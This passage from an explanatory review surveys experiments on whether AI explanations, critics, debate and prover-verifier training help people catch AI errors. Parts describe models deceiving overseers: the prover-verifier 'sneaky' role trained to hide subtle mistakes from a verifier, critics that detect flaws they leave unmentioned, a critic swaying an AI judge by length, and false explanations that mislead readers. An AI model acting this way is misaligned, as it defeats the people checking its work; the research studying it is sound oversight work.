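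The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. People accepted more errors with it than without it, which is part of what the critics fear. But if it had been equally convincing for right and wrong answers, the two rates would have risen about equally. DeepSeek V3 had instructions to defend every answer, but its defences still worked better when the answer was right. One likely reason is that it could defend a right answer with a real solution.

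People judged answers equally accurately with the reasoning trace and the two-sided explanation, at 60.4 per cent. With the trace, they accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. With the two-sided explanation, they accepted 7.3 points more of the right answers and 7.3 points fewer of the wrong ones. In both cases, the gap between the two acceptance rates widened to about 21 points. Judged by that gap, the trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved it. The difference was that people were readier to accept answers overall with the trace, accepting 64.5 per cent of them, compared with 57.3 per cent with the two-sided explanation.

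Whether the trace or the two-sided explanation is better depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each mistake is. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people accept them at the rates in the table. With the trace, they accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones. With the two-sided explanation, they accept about 609 right answers and 47 wrong ones. Avoiding those seven errors is worth losing 66 right answers for a doctor choosing a dose, but not for someone choosing a film.

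People who saw no explanation had the highest false trust, at 47.3 per cent. This contradicts Palod and colleagues' statement that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They suggest that participants who saw only the answer could not tell right answers from wrong ones, which is consistent with an accuracy of 53.8 per cent. If so, every kind of explanation helped people judge the answers at least a little. That would count against the view that fluent explanations simply hide errors, although people still accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they read.

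The samples were small, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments, so the two-sided explanation's main advantage, the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent in wrong answers accepted, amounts to about seven judgments. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. The rise of nearly 15 points in right answers accepted with a trace is harder to attribute to chance, but each person made several judgments, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent judgments would provide.

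The case against an answer sometimes contained no real criticism. On one problem, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The two-sided explanation gave a sound derivation and then listed mistakes someone could have made. For example, anyone who computed a later integral as −1 instead of 1 would get π²/4 + 2, another of the options. The explanation included no claim that R1 had made this mistake, and the derivation shows that it had not. An attentive reader could take the lack of a definite objection as a sign that the answer was right, but a hasty reader might see only a long list of doubts.

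### What people knew beforehand

Before seeing each answer, Palod and colleagues' participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Their accuracy in judging the AI's answer differed accordingly:

| Explanation | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
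| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Two-sided | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best without any explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. People who thought they might solve the problem were most accurate with the two-sided explanation, scoring almost 17 points higher than with the answer alone.

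The one-sided explanation helped this middle group nearly as much, but it did little for people who could not solve the problem. With it, they were right 51.2 per cent of the time, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. This fits the idea that explanations help by letting people check parts of them. Someone who remembers some calculus can notice a bad step in a derivation. Without that knowledge, they can judge the derivation only by how competent it seems. But the conditions were already small and these subgroups are smaller still. The reasoning trace also does not fit the pattern, since it helped people who could not solve the problem almost as much as those who might.

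### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, the participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations, 72.4 per cent of the two-sided ones, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the full traces. Ranking these texts by their likely faithfulness to how the AI reached its answer would give almost the reverse order, because DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations and had no part in producing the answers, while R1 wrote the trace as it worked out its own answer.

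People accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent of the time when they did not. But a helpful trace was only a weak clue that the answer was right. The published figures imply that about 45 per cent of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with about 56 per cent of the others. Participants seem to have given this clue too much weight. As a result, they judged 55.8 per cent of the answers correctly when they found the trace helpful and 66.7 per cent when they did not.

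Participants rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so accepting it may also have made them more inclined to say that the reasoning had helped.

Two-sided explanations did not have this problem. People who found them helpful were right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for those who did not, and accepted only slightly more of the AI's answers.

Another weakness of ratings is that raters disagree. Ajwani and colleagues found poor agreement among the people who rated their models' arguments for wrong answers. AI judges' ratings of fluency, correctness and convincingness also did not correlate significantly with people's ratings. A developer who selects explanations by such scores may mainly be selecting for the tastes of a particular panel.

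### Neutral and persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuading, more persuasive wording should make people accept more wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a larger test of this, with 320 people. GPT-4o predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a class, given facts such as the hours spent studying. It was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Participants saw the same facts and GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and then made their own prediction. Each person made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

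The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions. People did follow the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral narrative than when they saw the prediction alone. The persuasive narrative had a similar but less certain effect. With the extremely persuasive narrative, the increase shrank and people took longer to decide, so the exaggerated language may have put them off.

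People followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate, which may seem odd. Suppose that the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and that a narrative makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They would make 3.5 more correct choices and 1.5 more mistakes, a net gain of 2 points. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, acceptance would have to rise more than twice as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

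An exploratory analysis suggests that acceptance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing when the AI was wrong, and the narratives appear to have weakened that sense. The evidence is tentative, because a gain of 2 points would have been hard to detect with 80 people in each condition.

About 30 per cent of participants made more correct choices than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and about 31 per cent did with a neutral narrative. With the two persuasive styles, the figures were 22.5 and 23.8 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant, but they do not suggest that persuasive writing helped.

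As with predictions of reoffending, no narrative could give participants a way to check the answer before they decided.

### Arguments for false claims

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the accompanying verdict. The 589 participants rated how true 20 statements were, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after feedback from an AI. The statements were either news headlines or trivia. Some participants received only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also received reasons. Some of the feedback was wrong.

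Danry and colleagues generated the explanations by giving GPT-3 a statement and having it complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". For headlines, they then ranked the results automatically and checked them by hand, which left 28 headlines, each with one explanation arguing that it was true and one arguing that it was false. They call an explanation deceptive if it argues that a true statement is false or that a false statement is true. Any intention to deceive was the researchers', since GPT-3 was only completing a sentence.

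A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, most of the effect came from the verdict alone, and the explanation increased it by a little under half.

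The paper's title refers to a different result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that false explanations may be more novel or more emotional. A simpler possible reason is the limited rating scale. A person who gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. If people start out mostly right, false feedback can shift their ratings further, even when its arguments are no better. The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons does not have this problem, because people in both conditions can move equally far.

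Participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were not significantly less likely to be misled. Trust in AI made people more likely to follow a wrong verdict, but it did not increase the additional effect of giving reasons. Logically invalid explanations, which only appear to support their conclusion, were less credible and misled people less. This agrees with the evidence that listeners can recognise some bad arguments. But that ability gives limited protection, because a valid argument can rest on a false premise, and a reader who doesn't know the facts will not notice.

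### Flaws that readers notice and miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge an AI's reasoning as well as its answers. The researchers gave the AI 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, and had it reason step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They planted a single flaw in most of the explanations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail absent from both the picture and the description. Each of 800 people read one explanation and answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?"

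The table shows how many said yes. A verdict counts as right if it matched the dataset's label, which reflects other people's moral judgments.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details but well under half of the missing steps. They can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they have to think of a missing step themselves. The advice to walk to the car wash has this kind of flaw, because it leaves out the car.

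A wrong verdict made people more likely to say that the reasoning contained an error, but the table does not clearly show that it made them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. When the reasoning had no planted flaw, they still reported an error 27 per cent of the time if the verdict was wrong, compared with 4 per cent if it was right. Subtracting these rates from those for reasoning with a planted flaw leaves a difference for contradictions of 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong, and for missing steps of 27 and 21. Some of the extra reports may be fair, since people may reasonably suspect a fault in any argument that ends in a wrong verdict.

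People who noticed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system much less, rating their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed the flaw gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who read reasoning without a flaw. This matters most for missing steps, which people overlooked most often and which were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models.

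The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Among people who read a hedged text, 50.4 per cent reported an error, compared with 47.0 per cent for a neutral text and 40.5 per cent for a confident one. These figures include reasoning without a planted flaw, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. Tone hardly affected trust or agreement.

The experiment may understate what people notice, because someone who sees that a step is missing may not regard it as a "factual or logical error" and so may answer no. It may also overstate what people notice, because chatbot users aren't asked to look for errors and probably notice fewer than these participants did.

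AI models given the same question also had the most trouble with missing steps. Six models caught 30 to 68 per cent of the missing steps and 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90 per cent, but the model then also wrongly flagged half of the flawless texts.

### What the experiments varied

Only some of these experiments bear directly on whether AI explanations should resemble human ones. Pafla and colleagues come closest, because they compared explanations made by people with explanations made by machines and hid which was which. They varied whether the explanations contained the reasons that people give, and found no reliable difference in accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also included explanations from both experts and an AI, but they mainly compared showing an explanation with showing only the AI's confidence.

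Palod and colleagues varied how one-sided and how long the text was, and whether it came before or after the answer. Language models wrote all of their explanations in prose. They suspect that reasoning traces convince people by resembling an expert's thinking aloud, but they did not measure resemblance or compare the traces with a human expert's notes. The experiment on narratives varied persuasive style but kept the texts about the same length. Danry and colleagues varied whether feedback was true and whether it came with reasons, and Park and colleagues varied flaws and tone.

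Baer and colleagues varied how accurately explanations described the AI's process. They showed 200 people graphs with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. The highlights overlapped with the region that determined the classification by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Predictions were worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfectly accurate highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance. The experiment measured whether people could anticipate the AI's decisions, so it does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

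To isolate the effect of human form, an experiment would have to give the same information in ordinary language and in another format. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this with their mazes, and people overrelied on the AI more when it gave written directions than when it marked the path.

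## Explanations built to expose their own errors

Most answers people want from an AI can't be checked by tracing a line through a maze, so researchers have looked for other ways to make errors easier to find while keeping explanations readable. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides most measures against overreliance into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

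### Evidence for and against every option

After his survey of human explanation, Miller argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that AI systems should often stop recommending answers. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always announces an answer and argues for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. Miller calls systems that work like Prudence evaluative AI. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

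His example is a doctor who has to diagnose a skin lesion as one of seven conditions. The system highlights three plausible ones without recommending one, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen shows the evidence in favour, which is the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding. It also shows the evidence against, which is the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour. A doctor who had already settled on that diagnosis would see reasons to doubt it.

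Miller bases evaluative AI on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI will probably demand more effort. He recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely enough to spend time on each one.

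Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would have a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. A simple statistical model calculated how strongly each fact supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this band) ÷ P(fact | the other bands)]

Suppose 60 per cent of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, is the weight given to a fireplace. Because the weight is positive, a fireplace is evidence for a high price. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be about −1.1 and a fireplace would be evidence against a high price.

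One group saw the model's prediction and the weights for it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction. The third saw the weights for all three price bands but no prediction. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
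| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference | 8.3 points | 4.5 points | 22.3 points |

People who saw evidence for every band agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation, and with only slightly fewer right ones. They also took no longer. Simply hiding the prediction did not work, because people found it hard to use evidence without knowing what it was evidence for. But no group judged the houses without the model's help, so the study does not show how much any version improved on people's own judgment.

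The design hides the model's prediction, but this does not help when the prediction is wrong and the evidence contains the same mistake. One house belonged in the high band, but the model's evidence all favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high". All the participants chose "medium".

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar role for language models, which would present the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would have more to check, because a language model can generate false evidence as well as give real evidence the wrong weight.

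### Arguments on both sides

A two-sided explanation applies the same idea to prose. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. ChatGPT received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote either one explanation with its own verdict, or one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. Its verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims.

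The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's own verdict on the claim was right.

| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

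When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people who saw nothing but the claim. Arguments for both sides raised accuracy on these claims from 35 to 56 per cent, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent on the others. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the two designs give equal accuracy when

0.87 × (1 − e) + 0.35 × e = 0.73 × (1 − e) + 0.56 × e

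which gives *e* = 40 per cent. At ChatGPT's actual error rate of 22 per cent, these figures put the one-sided explanation ahead by about 6 points. The later study with exam problems, in which half the AI's answers were wrong, therefore tested two-sided explanations under favourable conditions.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and each condition had only 16 people, so the 40 per cent is a rough figure. The calculation also leaves out the Wikipedia passages, which worked at least as well overall as the two-sided arguments. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the one-sided explanation. Showing both took longest and was not significantly better than showing the passages alone.

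Two-sided arguments misled people when the false side sounded as well supported as the true one. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in wins. ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim both cited Wikipedia, but the first put Torre third and the second put him fifth. A reader who doesn't know the ranking can't tell which is right without looking it up. About 42 per cent of the reasons participants gave for their decisions were that they had chosen the more convincing side.

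In another 27 per cent, both arguments supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to produce an argument for the wrong side even when prompted to, which gave readers a useful clue. A model better at producing arguments for any position might give them fewer such clues.

### A separate critic

An AI can look for specific faults in an answer instead of making a case for each side. People then see the answer with a list of objections and can check each one. This should help when a fault is easier to confirm than to find, as programming errors often are.

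Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not. They also found 50 per cent more of the flaws that writers had planted in summaries written to mislead.

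These figures count the flaws people found but not the sound passages they wrongly criticised. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they did not mention in their critiques. A critique with no serious objections is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The programmers rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic to write critiques that would get high ratings. Training on ratings can teach a model to be convincing when it is wrong, but these raters had a description of the inserted bug, so they could check whether a critique had found it.

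In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer who reads that comment can confirm the problem in seconds.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

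McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating, and did not confirm a serious problem in the rest. Second reviewers who checked flawless-rated answers without critiques judged only 6 per cent to be substantially worse. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

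The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so more often than people. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by having a program generate several critiques and choose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. People who edited the critic's draft, often by deleting some of its comments, caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. They reported fewer false bugs than the critic did, but more than people working without it.

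False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and that a critic flags 80 of those and 20 per cent of the 900 sound programs. Of its 260 alarms, 180 are false. Someone who rejected every flagged program would lose 180 sound programs to avoid 80 bad ones, so the critic is useful only if people can check its objections with little effort.

### Debate before a human judge

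In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and can attack each other's arguments, and a person judges. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. The design copies a trial and depends on the hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one.

Early tests gave mixed results, as *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recounts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that arguments written by human debaters did not make judges more accurate when time was short. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between people, and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters,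 and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

In most of these experiments, the questions were about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters supported their arguments with quotations, and software confirmed that the quotations came from the story. The judge therefore had some facts that neither side could fake. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the debaters' advantage was access to the text rather than greater ability. Judges might do worse in a debate about advanced mathematics, where they could read every line and still not know which side was right.

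In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic could persuade an AI judge simply by writing more, until the researchers limited its word count. Human judges may have their own weaknesses that a debater could exploit.

### Training solutions to be checkable

A model can also learn to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with school mathematics problems, after finding that training only for correct answers made solutions harder to read. With that correctness-only training, the model solved more problems, but it wrote longer solutions that worked through the same problem in several ways, and some became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

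Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role wrong ones that do the same. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
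2. They train the prover, in both roles, to convince the new verifier.

The reward in the second stage depends on how far a solution scores above the average for similar attempts. For example, a solution that scores 0.6 above average in the helpful role earns +0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. Any solution that scores no better than average earns −1, whether or not it is correct.

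The sneaky role gives the verifier well-disguised mistakes to learn from. Without them, the verifier might accept anything neatly formatted, and the prover could earn high scores through style alone. A similar problem may explain why a different reward formula worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

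By the end of training, the model solved substantially more problems than at the start, and people judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as those it had written at the start. But it solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correct answers, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid this shortfall by using any method to find the answer and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

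The most encouraging result is that training the prover against a small verifier also helped people, even though nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. But as sneaky solutions became harder for the verifier to reject, they also became harder for people to reject, according to a pilot study with design flaws. In later rounds, a sneaky solution might contain just one subtle mistake, such as a phrase from the problem turned into the wrong equation. Anyone who used this method would therefore also produce a model skilled at hiding errors.

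The method depends on the size of the verifier. It worked when the researchers trained the verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether each solution is right. That rules out the questions people most need help with, unless a prover trained on known answers also writes checkable solutions to those questions.

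### Clues inside the text

Readers sometimes catch an error because the text shows signs of it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues that included the question about Brazil, explanations made the 308 participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as it did with the population figures, or when the answer came with sources.

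Si and colleagues found the same pattern in the reasons people gave for their decisions. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, about 41 per cent of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. One explanation said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in a New York cemetery. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to support the claim.

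Designers cannot rely on contradictions to reveal errors, because many wrong explanations contain none, and training for coherence may remove them. It would be better to have a program search for contradictions and highlight them before the reader decides. Sources are easier to add, but readers have to open them, and in the study by Ding and colleagues, readers opened links in only about a tenth of the replies that had them.

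A system can also explain why it is unsure. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a method for doing this in fact-checking. The explanation might be that two passages of evidence disagree about a date, which gives the reader something more specific to check than a percentage such as "60 per cent confident".

This can work only if the system is uncertain about the answers it gets wrong. Le and colleagues deliberately included houses that their model priced wrongly with little uncertainty. In such cases an uncertainty explanation gives no warning, so it would do no better than an ordinary explanation, and might do worse if readers took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

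Some errors come from the reader rather than the system. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about charts that explained an AI's decisions on credit limits. When participants wanted information that a chart lacked, they often guessed without realising it. For instance, someone who sees that a factor counted against an applicant might conclude that increasing it would help, though the chart does not show this.

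Giving participants more charts did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users when a chart cannot answer their question, explains why and offers one that can. In a test with 316 people, the chatbot made them significantly better at recognising conclusions that the charts did not support. The test measured how well people read explanations rather than whether they caught wrong decisions, but people who misread an explanation will find it harder to spot its errors.

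### Highlights that must reproduce the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design that guarantees a connection between an explanation and the decision. In the film review example, the selector acted before the predictor, so it could make the real decision in secret. Their alternative, called predict-select-verify, reverses the order:

1. The predictor classifies the whole text.
2. The selector highlights some of the words.
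3. The predictor classifies the highlighted words alone, and the system shows the highlight only if the decision is the same.

The selector can no longer influence the decision, because the predictor has already made it. The explanation also doesn't reduce the predictor's accuracy. By contrast, on one set of film reviews, systems that classified from selected words made 13 to 22 per cent more errors than similar models that read the full text.

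The highlighted words are guaranteed to be enough to produce the decision, but they may not be what produced it. If the predictor classifies the film review as negative because of "Iran", the selector could still highlight "disappointed", and the highlight would pass the check if that word alone also led to a negative verdict. The reader would then see real evidence for the verdict but not the word that caused it. A highlight can also pass the check and be almost useless. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder in which the single word "nice" would support a positive verdict.

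To get more informative highlights, they let the user question the decision. The user names another label and highlights words that seem to support it. If the predictor gives that label when it reads only those words, a program searches for the fewest extra words that restore the original decision. They tried an automatic version on a news story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones. A model had filed the story under science and technology instead of business, but would have filed it correctly without the headline. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the mistake.

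That shows a developer where to look, and it might expose "Iran" in the same way. But Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate the method only with examples, so we still don't know whether it helps people catch errors.

### Persuasive objections that are wrong

People also have to judge the objections that an AI critic writes. Like an explanation, an objection doesn't help them evaluate the answer if it is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. An unfounded objection can even make them reject a correct answer they would otherwise have accepted.

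People may also prefer the side that misleads them. Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments rated the model as more collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than against one, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards. Each participant heard only one side, and hearing an opponent might have reduced the effect. But a judge who is partly swayed by which debater seems more helpful could still choose the wrong one.

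Adding another critic to check the first only postpones the problem, unless the new critic's objections are easier to check than the original answer. A programmer can check the "/safedir" objection by trying the attack, but judging an objection that a business plan is too optimistic may take as much knowledge as judging the plan.

Several of these designs copy human ways of handling the same difficulty. Debate resembles a trial, the critic a colleague reviewing code, and evaluative AI a careful adviser. The human versions also depend on protections, such as cross-examination and independent reviewers, that two copies of one model don't automatically provide.

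Other designs do things that people cannot do to one another. The prover-verifier game trains a model to write honest proofs by also training it to write fraudulent ones, which no school does with its students. Another test removes all but three words of a classifier's input and runs the classifier again. A computer can do this in moments, but nobody can make a judge forget most of the evidence and decide the case again. The test's result does not depend on whether anyone finds the three words convincing.
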